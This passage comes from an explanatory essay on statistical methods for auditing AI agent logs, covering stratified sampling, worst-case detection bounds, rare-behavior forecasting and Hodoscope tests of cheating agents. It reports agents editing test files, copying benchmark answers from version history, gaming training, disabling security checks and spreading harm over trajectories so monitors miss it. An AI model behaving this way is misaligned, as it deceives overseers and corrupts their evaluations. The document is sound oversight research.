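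Singh gives a formula for the penalty. If aₕ is the share of reviews that cluster h receives and aₕ* is its best share, then, for samples that are small compared with their clusters,

variance / best possible variance = Σ (aₕ*)²/aₕ

Giving a cluster twice its best share halves that cluster's term in the sum, while giving it a tenth of its best share multiplies the term by ten. An auditor who is unsure about a large cluster should therefore read more of its transcripts rather than fewer.

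Automatic scores can produce the same mistake. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tested a rule that assigns few human reviews to outputs whose scores are close to 0 or 1, on the assumption that nearly everyone would agree with those scores. In the highest-scoring group of one system's outputs, people gave a positive verdict only 77% of the time, so verdicts still varied widely and the rule had assigned that group too few reviews.

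A cautious auditor can allocate half of the reviews in proportion to cluster size and the other half according to the guesses. Every cluster then gets at least half of its proportional share, so the variance is at most twice that of proportional allocation. In the running example, splitting the reviews this way raises the standard error only from 0.25 to 0.26 percentage points when the guesses are right. With the bad guess about code edits, it lowers the standard error from 0.43 to 0.25.

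The guesses also apply to only one kind of misbehavior. Suppose the agents also misreport test results in 1% of code edits and nowhere else. The standard error of the estimated misreporting rate would be 0.49 percentage points under the allocation designed for out-of-scope actions, compared with 0.37 under proportional allocation. An unequal allocation also raises or lowers the chance of finding the 20 unknown episodes, depending on which clusters contain them.

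### Learning the rates from a pilot

The auditor can use part of the budget for a pilot and allocate the rest based on the results. Neyman describes a survey of Polish workers that did this, with 235 small census districts in a preliminary study and 1,621 in the main sample. The number of workers varies widely between districts, so even a small pilot gives some information about the variation within a stratum. When harm is rare, however, a small pilot may include no harmful trajectories and therefore show no variation within a cluster.

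Suppose the auditor in the running example begins with 25 reviews from each cluster. There is a 52% chance that all 75 reviews outside permission changes are clean. If they are, the estimated variance in those three clusters is zero, and Neyman's formula assigns all 400 remaining reviews to permission changes. The auditor will then estimate a prevalence of about 0.4%, with a calculated standard error of less than 0.04 percentage points, even though the estimate misses almost half of the harm.

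In one test of how badly such rules can fail, Morikawa and colleagues used five strata of invented data with error rates from 2% to 35%. A rule that set its allocation once, after a very small pilot, had up to 38 times the squared error of the best allocation. A rule that updated its variance estimates after every observation and always sampled where the next one seemed most useful had up to 79 times the squared error of the best allocation. Equal allocation never had more than 1.5 times.

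They saw the same pattern when they divided online comments into fifths by a text classifier's confidence and estimated how often the classifier misjudged them. The best allocation of 2,000 labels would have given 703 to the least confident fifth, but the continually updating rule gave it 1,506. The rule's squared error grew from 1.8 times that of the best allocation at 100 labels to 34 times at 2,000. Once a few observations happened to make a stratum look uniform, the rule tended to give it few further labels.

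The proposed method, TS-Neyman, also chooses one observation at a time, but it accounts for how uncertain each variance estimate is. Before each choice, it randomly draws a plausible variance for every stratum from a range that narrows as observations accumulate. It then samples the stratum where one more observation would help most if those variances were correct. Strata with few observations have wide ranges, so the method keeps sampling them. In the test with invented data, its squared error stayed within about 15% of the best. The method needs each result before it makes the next choice, which is awkward for a team of reviewers working in parallel.

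A simpler remedy is to add one imaginary harmful trajectory and one imaginary harmless one to each cluster's pilot before calculating the variances. If the only harmful trajectories in the pilot are five permission changes, this method allocates the 500 reviews to 339 code edits, 97 data analyses, 39 deployments and the 25 permission changes already read. This allocation has a standard error of 0.30 percentage points.

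Morikawa and colleagues also advise setting a minimum number of reviews for every stratum. An allocation that minimizes the error of one average may leave too few reviews for small strata that matter for other reasons, such as safety.

Combining the pilot with the main sample can bias the prevalence estimate. If the pilot finds no harm in a cluster, the auditor reviews few more trajectories from it, and its estimate tends to stay at zero. If the pilot happens to find harm, the auditor reviews many more, which tends to bring the estimate back down. Because underestimates are corrected less than overestimates, the overall estimate is too low on average. The auditor can avoid this by using the pilot only to set the allocation and estimating prevalence from the later reviews alone.

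### Reading whole groups

The precision lost through whole-group sampling depends on how similar the members of a group are.

Let σ² be the variance of a single review's outcome, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two trajectories from the same group. If the auditor reads m trajectories from a group, the sum of the outcomes has a variance of mσ² from the individual reviews, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. The total is

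mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Averaging over k groups drawn at random gives a variance of

σ²/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

An estimate from a simple random sample of km trajectories would have a variance of σ²/(km), so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The derivation assumes that the groups are similar in size and that the auditor samples only a small fraction of them.

With 20 groups of 25 trajectories and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, so the 500 reviews give about the same precision as 61 independent ones. At a prevalence of 0.73%, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence. An auditor who calculated the margin of error as if the 500 reviews were independent would get a margin almost three times too narrow.

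| Groups drawn | Trajectories read per group | Design effect (ρ = 0.3) | Equivalent number of independent reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 227 |
| 20 | 25 | 8.2 | 61 |
| 5 | 100 | 30.7 | 16 |

Reading more trajectories from each group soon adds little information. If the correlation within groups is 0.3, reading five trajectories from each of 20 groups gives as much information as about 45 independent reviews. Reading more from the same groups cannot raise that figure above 20/0.3, or about 67. Neyman compares choosing a few large groups to staking £100 on one even bet, when a hundred £1 bets would almost certainly limit the gain or loss to £15 or £20.

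In the running example, differences between the four clusters account for 11% of the variance among trajectories, so two trajectories from the same cluster have a correlation of about 0.11. Proportional stratification reduces the variance of the estimate by the same 11%. If the frame consisted of many small groups with the same correlation, reading 25 trajectories from each chosen group would multiply the variance of the estimate by 3.6.

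Whole groups can still be worth reading when the first transcript in a group takes much more work than the rest. A reviewer may need two hours to learn how an unfamiliar codebase works and which actions its owner has allowed, and then only ten minutes for each transcript. If c₁ is the cost of starting a group and c₂ the cost of each review, the number per group that gives the smallest variance for a given total cost is

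m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Here c₁/c₂ is 12, so the best number of transcripts to review per codebase is about five if ρ is 0.3 and about 15 if ρ is 0.05. The table shows what 100 hours of work would achieve at a ρ of 0.3, assuming there are plenty of codebases to choose from.

| Transcripts per codebase | Codebases | Transcripts read | Equivalent number of independent reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
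| 1 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 5 | 35 | 176 | 80 |
| 25 | 16 | 405 | 49 |

Sometimes an auditor has no alternative to sampling whole groups. The Polish census kept its forms in bundles of about 250 people each, and Neyman considered it practically impossible to draw individuals from them. He sampled bundles within strata instead, and recommended making such groups as small as possible. An auditor may face a similar constraint if each customer must give permission before anyone can read its logs.

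Reading a whole cluster also helps an auditor investigate a known case. If a random review finds an agent disabling a security check, the auditor may want to read every similar trajectory to see how far the problem extends. These extra trajectories should not count toward the prevalence estimate, since the auditor chose them because of the harm.

### One central example per cluster

Many clustering tools display the transcript nearest each cluster's center, and reading these is a quick way to see the range of what the agents do. A reviewer could learn more about that range from 500 central examples than from 500 random transcripts, most of which would be routine code edits.

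The central examples cannot support an estimate of prevalence. Each one is certain to be selected, and every other member of its cluster has an inclusion probability of zero. Singh writes the error that results from letting one member stand for its whole cluster as

error = Σ (cluster size) × (outcome of the representative − average outcome in the cluster)

The error is certain to be zero only if all members of each cluster have the same outcome. In the running example, the four central members are most likely all harmless, which would make the estimate zero. If only the central permission change were harmful, the estimate would be 2%. No combination of four outcomes gives 0.73%. Using more clusters would allow other estimates, but a cluster's harmful members may well be atypical and far from its center.

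*Boundaries of Statistical Inference* (2020) compares this kind of selection to judging a container of apples by its top layer. The layer is a good sample if the apples are well mixed and a bad one if the grocer has put the best on top, but nobody can tell which is true from the top layer alone.

Statisticians once viewed hand-picked samples more favorably. In the 1920s, the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose part of the 1921 census to preserve. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample matched the national averages on seven characteristics, but it often differed from the country on others. Neyman used this case to argue for random draws within strata. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, credits his paper with laying the foundations of probability sampling.

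An auditor who wants both an overview and an estimate can read one random member of each cluster instead of the central one. This takes no more work, and weighting each result by cluster size makes the estimate unbiased. Reading two random members per cluster also lets the auditor estimate the standard error. The auditor can still include the central example if it counts only for itself and random draws represent the rest of the cluster.

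### Weighting by inclusion probability

The stratified estimate works when all the trajectories in a cluster have the same chance of selection. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a more general method that allows a different chance for every item. If πᵢ is the inclusion probability of trajectory i, and yᵢ is 1 if the trajectory is harmful and 0 if it is not, then

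estimated prevalence = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum covers the reviewed trajectories. Over many samples, each harmful episode contributes exactly one on average, so the estimate is unbiased as long as no inclusion probability is zero.

Under the Neyman allocation in the running example, a code edit has a 200 in 70,000 chance of being sampled, so a harmful one in the sample would count as 350 episodes. A harmful data analysis counts as 157, a deployment as 79 and a permission change as 28. The sample with 0, 1, 2 and 14 harmful episodes in these clusters, respectively, gives an estimated total of 705, or 0.70% of the frame, the same as the stratified formula.

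The general method, weighting each trajectory by the inverse of its inclusion probability, is useful when trajectories can enter the sample by more than one route. Suppose the auditor draws 0.1% of all trajectories at random and, separately, 20% of those in which the agent deleted a file. The probability that both draws miss a trajectory with a deletion is 0.999 × 0.8, so its inclusion probability is about 20.1% and its weight is about 5. A trajectory without a deletion has a weight of 1,000. The auditor has to record these probabilities when drawing the sample, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

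Large weights also magnify a reviewer's mistakes. One false alarm among the code edits would wrongly add 350 episodes to the total, while one among the permission changes would add 28. Reviewers who have time to reread only some of the reported cases should start with those that have the largest weights.

### Sampling in proportion to possible damage

Counting harmful episodes gives the same weight to an agent renaming the wrong file as to one deleting a customer database. Financial auditors have a similar problem with invoices of very different sizes, and many of them use monetary-unit sampling. *Monetary unit sampling*, HighBond's documentation for audit software, explains that the software numbers every cent in the records, selects some of the cents, and picks the records that contain them. A $1,000 record is therefore four times as likely to be selected as a $250 one. GAO's *Financial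 Audit Manual* (2026) includes an example of how to document the method.

For agents, the auditor can replace the dollar amount with a score for the damage a trajectory could have done, based on what the agent had access to. If trajectory i has a score of dᵢ and all the scores add up to D, its inclusion probability is

πᵢ = n × dᵢ/D

Suppose each code edit in the running example scores 1, each data analysis 2, each deployment 10 and each permission change 25. The scores add up to 240,000. The 500 reviews would include, on average, 146 code edits, 83 data analyses, 167 deployments and 104 permission changes.

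Because each trajectory's chance of selection is proportional to its score, the raw share of harmful trajectories in this sample estimates how much of the total possible damage lies in harmful episodes. In this example, that share would average 4.9%, although only 0.73% of all trajectories are harmful. The auditor can also estimate ordinary prevalence from the same reviews by weighting each result by 1/πᵢ. The standard error would be about 0.27 percentage points, close to that of Neyman allocation, because the scores here rise with the harm rates. If the high-scoring trajectories were mostly harmless, the prevalence estimate could easily be worse than one from a simple random sample.

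The method depends on how accurate the scores are. An invoice has an amount on it, but someone has to judge how much damage an agent could have done, and the log may not show everything the agent could reach. A trajectory given a tenth of its proper score has a tenth of its proper chance of selection. One with a score of zero can't be selected, so the auditor should give every trajectory at least a small positive score. Any trajectory with a score above D/n, which is 480 in this example, would have a calculated probability of more than one. The auditor should read all such trajectories and divide the remaining reviews among the rest.

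## Worst-case bounds on finding rare harm

Unequal allocations and damage scores both depend on some idea of where harm is likely. The auditor in the running example has no such idea about the 20 unknown episodes, so no way of choosing 500 trajectories can guarantee a better chance of including at least one of them than the 9.5% that a simple random sample gives. The proof is a counting argument that also shows what an auditor must know to do better.

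### Why no plan can guarantee more

Suppose k of the N trajectories are harmful and the auditor can read n. A placement is one possible set of k harmful trajectories. There are C(N, k) placements, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

1. Take any fixed list of n trajectories. It misses a placement if all k harmful trajectories are among the N − n that are not on the list. There are C(N − n, k) such placements, so every list of length n misses the same fraction of placements, C(N − n, k)/C(N, k).
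2. Suppose the auditor picks the list by lot, with any probabilities. Each list that could come up still misses this fraction, so the chance of a miss, averaged over all placements, is also C(N − n, k)/C(N, k).
3. The chances for individual placements cannot all be below their average. At least one placement therefore has a miss probability of C(N − n, k)/C(N, k) or more.
4. A simple random sample treats all trajectories alike, so its miss probability is the same for every placement and must equal the average. No other plan has a lower miss probability in its worst case.

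If two of the twelve invented trajectories from the first section are harmful, those two can occupy 66 different pairs of positions. An auditor who always reads numbers 1 to 6 will miss both in the 15 placements where they fall among numbers 7 to 12. An auditor who reads six at random has a 23% chance (15/66) of missing both, wherever they are. Averaged over all placements, both plans have a 23% chance of missing the harm, but in the worst case the fixed list is certain to miss it.

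If 20 of 100,000 trajectories are harmful, an auditor who reviews 500 has a 90.5% chance of missing all 20 and a 9.5% chance of finding at least one. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, a paper by Aslam, Popa and Rivest on checking election results, points out that swapping the numbers of harmful and reviewed items doesn't change the formula's answer. An auditor who reviews 20 trajectories when 500 are harmful therefore has the same 9.5% chance of finding at least one.

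Giving every trajectory the same chance of selection is not enough to reach the bound when there are several harmful episodes. Suppose the trajectories are divided into 1,000 groups of 100, and the auditor reads five whole groups drawn at random. Each trajectory has a 0.5% chance of selection, as in a simple random sample of the same size. But if all 20 harmful episodes are in one group, the auditor has only a 0.5% chance of reading any of them.

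A similar bound holds when transcripts take different amounts of time to read. Suppose reading everything would take T hours and the auditor has H. A plan that includes every transcript with a probability of at least q takes at least qT hours on average, so q cannot exceed H/T. An auditor who reads only short transcripts can cover more of them, but cannot find harm in the long ones. *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (Lidbetter and Lin, 2017) studies a game in which one player hides objects in boxes and another opens the boxes to find them, with a cost for each box. If there is one object, and the hider chooses each box with a probability proportional to its cost, every search order has the same average cost.

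### Predictable choices

A fixed list can fail completely, so an auditor who faces an opponent needs to draw at random. Aslam and colleagues consider someone who tries to change an election result by altering the count in as few voting districts as possible. They assume this person would dare to change at most 20% of the votes in any district. If the winning margin is 1% and there are 400 districts of equal size, the person must alter at least ten. Officials then need to recount 103 random districts by hand for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered district.

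Aslam and colleagues also consider a rule that lets the losing candidate pick some districts to recount. They don't count these picks toward the 95%, because the candidate might choose only districts with correct counts. The picks still help slightly by leaving fewer districts for the random draw to cover. An auditor can treat hunches about agent transcripts the same way, following them up without counting them toward the guaranteed detection probability.

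A predictable audit plan can fail even without an opponent. An auditor who always reads the 500 trajectories with the highest risk scores will miss every harmful episode with a low score, however many there are. Repeating the audit with the same logs and scores would not help, whereas a second random sample would give each episode another chance of selection.

### Choosing each review in light of the last

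Adapting the plan as the reviews come in does not raise the guaranteed detection probability, because every verdict is "harmless" until the auditor finds harm. Suppose a rule picks each trajectory based on the earlier verdicts. Before the audit, the auditor could run this rule with "harmless" as every verdict and list the n trajectories it picks. The adaptive plan finds harm only if a harmful trajectory is on that list, so it misses harm in the same fraction of placements as any other list of n trajectories. If the rule uses random numbers, each sequence of random numbers produces one such list, so the average fraction is the same.

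The counting argument assumes that reviewing a transcript reveals only whether that transcript is harmful. A harmless transcript may also contain a clue to harm elsewhere, such as an error message caused by another agent's run. The argument doesn't account for reviewers who follow such clues.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, discuss a more general result, known as a "no free lunch" theorem. Search methods that never examine the same item twice all perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, whether the methods are adaptive or fixed, and for any measure of performance based on the results they see. On average, a searcher examines (N + 1)/(k + 1) items to find the first of k targets among N. For the 20 unknown episodes, this is about 4,760 reviews, more than nine times the budget.

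### The worst case for estimating prevalence

Random sampling has a similar guarantee when the goal is an estimate. According to *Optimal Experimental Design and Estimation when Potential Outcomes are Bounded* (2026), Hodges and Lehmann proved in 1982 that simple random sampling, with a suitable estimator, has the smallest possible worst-case squared error when all outcomes lie in the same known range. The estimator pulls the sample average toward the middle of the range, which is 50% prevalence for a yes-or-no outcome. This makes little sense if the auditor already knows that harm is rare.

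Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes*, allow each item to have its own range of possible values and consider only unbiased estimates. The plan that does best in the worst case selects items independently, with probabilities proportional to the widths of their ranges and capped at one. If the auditor only wants to count harmful episodes, every trajectory's range is 0 to 1, so all should have the same chance of selection. If the auditor wants to add up damage, and trajectory i could have caused anything from no damage to dᵢ, its chance of selection should be proportional to dᵢ. This justifies sampling in proportion to possible damage without relying on guesses about how often each kind of trajectory is harmful.

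This plan's estimator is a poor choice for rare harm. When an average of 500 out of 100,000 trajectories are reviewed, its standard error is 2.2 percentage points at any prevalence. The ordinary estimate from a simple random sample has about the same standard error at a prevalence of 50%, its worst case, but only 0.38 points at the running example's prevalence of 0.73%.

### What the worst case assumes

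In the worst case, nothing the auditor can see about a trajectory indicates whether it is harmful. Igel and Toussaint show that all audit plans do equally well on average exactly when any two placements of the same number of harmful trajectories are equally likely. Under this condition, the harm would have to be as likely to fall on 20 trajectories that all change permissions as on any particular 20 scattered over the sampling frame.

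Real harm rarely satisfies this condition. Igel and Toussaint prove that it fails whenever there is a limit on how much neighboring items can differ, for example if trajectories with similar actions tend to have similar outcomes. In the running example, the known misbehavior is concentrated in permission changes, so the clusters help find it.

To target an unknown harm, an auditor has to know which clusters are more likely to contain it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) warns that an uneven distribution of real problems does not, by itself, show which search method to use. An auditor may be right that harm is concentrated in some clusters and still search the wrong ones.

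### The break-even rule

Suppose all the harm is in cluster h, which has N_h trajectories, and the auditor reads n_h of them at random. A single harmful episode has a chance of n_h/N_h of being in the sample, compared with n/N under simple random sampling. The plan is therefore better than random sampling if

n_h/N_h > n/N

If the cluster contains k harmful episodes, the plan misses all of them with probability about (1 − n_h/N_h)ᵏ, and a simple random sample misses them all with probability about (1 − n/N)ᵏ. The plan is therefore again better when its sampling rate in the cluster, n_h/N_h, is higher than n/N, and worse when it is lower. When the two rates are equal, the plan has a tiny advantage.

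The sampling rates of the clusters, weighted by cluster size, always average to n/N:

Σ (N_h/N) × (n_h/N_h) = n/N

An auditor who reads more than the average share of one cluster must read less than the average share of another. In the running example, the average share is 0.5%. Under Neyman allocation, which makes the prevalence estimate as precise as possible, the auditor reads 0.29% of the code edits, 0.64% of the data analyses, 1.3% of the deployments and 3.6% of the permission changes. Compared with random sampling, this makes the auditor more likely to find harm in the three smaller clusters and less likely to find it in code edits.

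The table shows the chance of reading at least one of the 20 unknown episodes if they are all in the same cluster.

| Plan | All in code edits | All in data analyses | All in deployments | All in permission changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Equal | 3.5% | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| Neyman | 5.6% | 12% | 22% | 52% |
| Half proportional, half Neyman | 7.6% | 11% | 16% | 34% |
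| Permission changes only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

If the 20 episodes were distributed at random over the whole frame, each of the five plans would have an average detection probability of 9.5%, which follows from the counting argument.

Simple random sampling has the best guarantee, but an auditor with even a weak suspicion may prefer another plan. Suppose the auditor believes that the 20 episodes are either all code edits or all permission changes. Compared with simple random sampling, Neyman allocation raises the chance of detection from 9.5% to 52% if they are permission changes and lowers it to 5.6% if they are code edits. It therefore gives the better overall chance if the probability of permission changes is above about 8.5%. The auditor might reasonably suspect permission changes because they give an agent more ways to do harm. That suspicion comes from knowledge about agents, and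 the clusters only let the auditor act on it.

### Harm split over several trajectories

Some harm is visible only to a reviewer who reads several trajectories together. For example, six agents might each loosen one access rule for a sensible reason, and the six changes together might expose a private database. If the auditor reads a fraction f of all trajectories at random, the chance of including at least j of m parts is approximately

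Σ C(m, i) × fⁱ × (1 − f)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from j to m

| Share of trajectories read | At least one of six parts | At least two | At least three | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.04% | 0.0002% | less than one in 60 trillion |
| 10% | 47% | 11% | 1.6% | one in a million |
| 50% | 98% | 89% | 66% | 1.6% |

With 500 reviews, an auditor has almost no chance of seeing two of the six parts of the same harm. If the auditor reads a small fraction f of the trajectories, the chance of including two parts is about 15f², so doubling the number of reviews roughly quadruples it. The auditor would have to read 58% of the trajectories for a 95% chance of including at least two parts, and 99% for a 95% chance of including all six.

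Sampling whole groups can do far better here, although it usually estimates prevalence less precisely. Suppose all six trajectories come from one account, and the auditor draws accounts of similar size at random and reads everything in them. Reading 10% of the accounts gives a 10% chance of including all six trajectories, compared with one in a million if the auditor samples 10% of trajectories individually. Behavior clusters may not have this advantage, because the six trajectories may look different. The auditor needs groups that keep related work together, such as accounts, projects or the systems the agents changed.

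Adapting the plan helps once a reviewer recognizes one part. In a version of Lidbetter and Lin's game, several objects can share a box and each opening reveals only one of them. With two boxes and two objects, a searcher who always picks at random among the boxes that might still hold an object opens 2.75 boxes on average if both objects are in the same one. The best strategy is to open the same box again two-thirds of the time after finding the first object, which takes about 2.67 openings on average wherever the objects are. In an audit, this would mean reading more from the same account after a find, while still checking some others.

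### Forecasting from the tail

One reply to the bound is that a harmless result can provide more information than just that no harm occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such information to predict failures that have not yet occurred. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query may have a 1% probability of producing a given behavior even if the model's one recorded answer was harmless. They call this probability the query's elicitation probability.

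Their method has five steps:

1. Take a few hundred queries from the same source as those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each query.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
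5. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three standard distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line in its tail.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1%. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so using ten times as many queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 has a −ln p of about 3.1, which is a probability of 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 has a probability of 13%.

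Jones and colleagues tested this with queries meant to make Claude models reveal how to produce dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact answer, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers.

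The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. It also requires a definition of the behavior to measure its probability, so it can't be applied to the unknown harm in the running example. Even a perfect forecast would give the size of the risk without identifying which recorded trajectories are harmful.

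### Applying forecasts to agent logs

An ordinary log contains one run of each task, so an auditor would have to rerun the tasks many times to estimate elicitation probabilities. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

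Angell and colleagues also reduce the number of samples needed. Their method samples from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a case. This is the same principle as weighting trajectories by inclusion probability. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights and an AI judge to recognize harm, and was tested only on single answers, not on agents with tools. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude,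 so a forecast may not hold if users start to phrase their tasks differently.

Rerunning an agent's task is harder than asking a question again, because the files and websites the agent used may have changed. OpenAI researchers faced this problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). To predict how a new model would behave in use, they had it write the next response in real conversations with an earlier model, then used AI graders to count 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking," a way of gaming the training process that first appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one. With a perfect simulation, the largest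 error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Williams and colleagues divide the problem of finding rare misbehavior into simulating enough conversations and recognizing misbehavior in them. They set a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehavior. By the rule of three, a search would need about 100,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including a case at that rate, and more to detect one if the graders overlooked some cases.

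### Collecting more informative features

An auditor can also avoid the bound by recording information that separates harmful trajectories from harmless ones. Useful fields might include which files and permissions changed, what systems the agent could reach, and whether the user had approved each change. Such a field can help a great deal even if it detects harm poorly. For example, if a field marks 1,000 of the 100,000 trajectories and the auditor reads 250 of the marked ones and 250 of the rest, the auditor reads 25% of the marked trajectories, whereas a random sample of 500 would include about 0.5% of them.

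| Unknown episodes that are marked | Chance of reading at least one of the 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 95% |

If the field were unrelated to the harm, it would mark an average of 0.2 of the 20 episodes, and the average detection probability would again be 9.5%. If it marks just one of the 20, the detection probability is about three times that of a simple random sample. But an agent may behave so that its harmful work looks routine, and the field may then mark none of the episodes. In that case, the 250 reviews of unmarked trajectories have a 4.9% chance of finding a harmful episode, about half that of a simple random sample of 500.

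## Tests of cluster-guided review

The worst-case bounds matter less if harmful trajectories differ from harmless ones in ways that an algorithm can detect. Researchers have begun to test whether they do, with different measures: how soon a reviewer finds a first case, how many of the selected transcripts are useful, whether people draw correct conclusions from a group of examples, and how often a monitor catches a harmful plan split over many accounts. None of these tests measures how accurately an auditor can estimate prevalence, so the case for using clusters to estimate it still depends on the arithmetic of stratified sampling.

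### How Hodoscope ranks actions

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to help reviewers find kinds of misbehavior that nobody has described yet. It compares groups of trajectories, such as several models on the same tasks or one model on two sets of tasks. If only one model cheats on a benchmark, its cheating appears as a type of action that is common for that model and rare for the others.

Hodoscope takes five steps:

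1. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. For example, printing lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic."
2. An embedding model converts each summary into 3,072 numbers.
3. A method called t-SNE places the summaries on a flat map, with similar ones close together. Smaller groups get extra weight so that the largest group does not determine the layout.
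4. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map and compares this with the other groups.
5. The tool ranks the actions of the group under review.

The comparison in step 4 is a subtraction. At a point x on the map, the density difference is

Δ(x) = f(x) − g(x)

where f(x) is the density of the reviewed group's actions at that point and g(x) is the average density of the other groups' actions there. Suppose every model often runs the test suite, so f and g are both 0.20 in that part of the map. The difference is zero. In another part, the reviewed model has a density of 0.06 and the others average 0.01. The difference is 0.05, so this region stands out even though it contains fewer of the model's actions.

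Reading only the region with the largest difference would produce many near-duplicates. The ranking therefore also rewards distance from the actions already chosen:

score = w × distance to the nearest action already chosen

The weight w rises with the density difference. It is 1 where the group stands out most, 0.1 where the difference is zero, and 0 where the group is rarest compared with the others. The action with the highest weight comes first on the list. After that, an action's score is its weight times its distance, so an action with a weight of 0.5 at a distance of 1 scores 0.5 and comes before one with a weight of 0.9 at a distance of 0.2, which scores 0.18. Reviewers can also ignore the ranking and explore the map in a web browser, where red marks the regions in which a group stands out.

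### Three benchmarks with cheating agents

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Group under review | Comparison | Misbehavior | Share of the group's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 (940 actions) | 14 other models | Copying answers from version history | 17.3% |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks (26,375 actions) | GPT-5 on the original tasks | Editing test files | 1.1% |
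| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 (4,006 actions) | Four other models | Looking up answers in version history | 3.3% |

The Commit0 benchmark asks agents to rewrite code that its makers removed from real software projects. The makers had left the original code in the version history, and nobody had reported this. On the map, MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of version-history commands, and reading a few of them revealed the loophole. After the maintainers closed it, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, each of the smaller drops is about two tasks and could partly be chance.

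The other two benchmarks contained known problems. ImpossibleBench consists of tasks with no honest solution, so any agent that passes must have cheated. The map separated several ways of cheating, including changing what a test expects and adding code that handles only the tested case. On SWE-bench, reviewers using the tool rediscovered the version-history loophole that an AI judge had mistaken for routine work.

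In all three cases, the reviewers needed less than ten minutes and read at most 12 actions. They had designed the tool, so other people might take longer.

### How soon the first case appears

In a more formal test, Zhong and colleagues measured the position of the first misbehaving action in the ranking. They used fixed rules to decide which actions counted as misbehavior; on ImpossibleBench, for example, any edit to a test file counted. They repeated the test ten times, each time with a random half of every group's actions. The table gives the average positions, where lower numbers are better.

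| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope with cheaper AI models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries (raw text) | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Diverse actions only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| HDBSCAN, tuned with the answers | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope found the first case 6 to 23 times sooner than a random order did. The random results are close to the (N + 1)/(k + 1) expected for a group with N actions and k targets, so the baseline is fair.

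Choosing diverse actions did worse than random order on all three benchmarks. This method always picks the action farthest from those already chosen, which spreads the reviews evenly over the map. A region's share of the reviews then depends on its area rather than on how many actions it contains. The misbehavior in these tests tended to form compact clusters. If such a cluster contains 3% of the actions but covers 1% of the map, an even spread gives it about 1% of the reviews, a third of what it would get in random order. An auditor who reads one trajectory from every cluster runs a similar risk. Even coverage might work better for finding a single isolated case, but none of the three benchmarks tested this.

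The comparison between groups mattered less than one would expect from the tool's design. Without it, the tool ranks actions highest in the densest parts of the group's own map. This ranking still placed the first case at position 1 on Commit0 and 4 on SWE-bench, probably because version-history commands resemble one another and so sit close together on the map. On ImpossibleBench, where test edits were a small share of a much larger set of actions, dropping the comparison moved the first case from position 4 to 62, though the result varied widely between repetitions (standard deviation 72).

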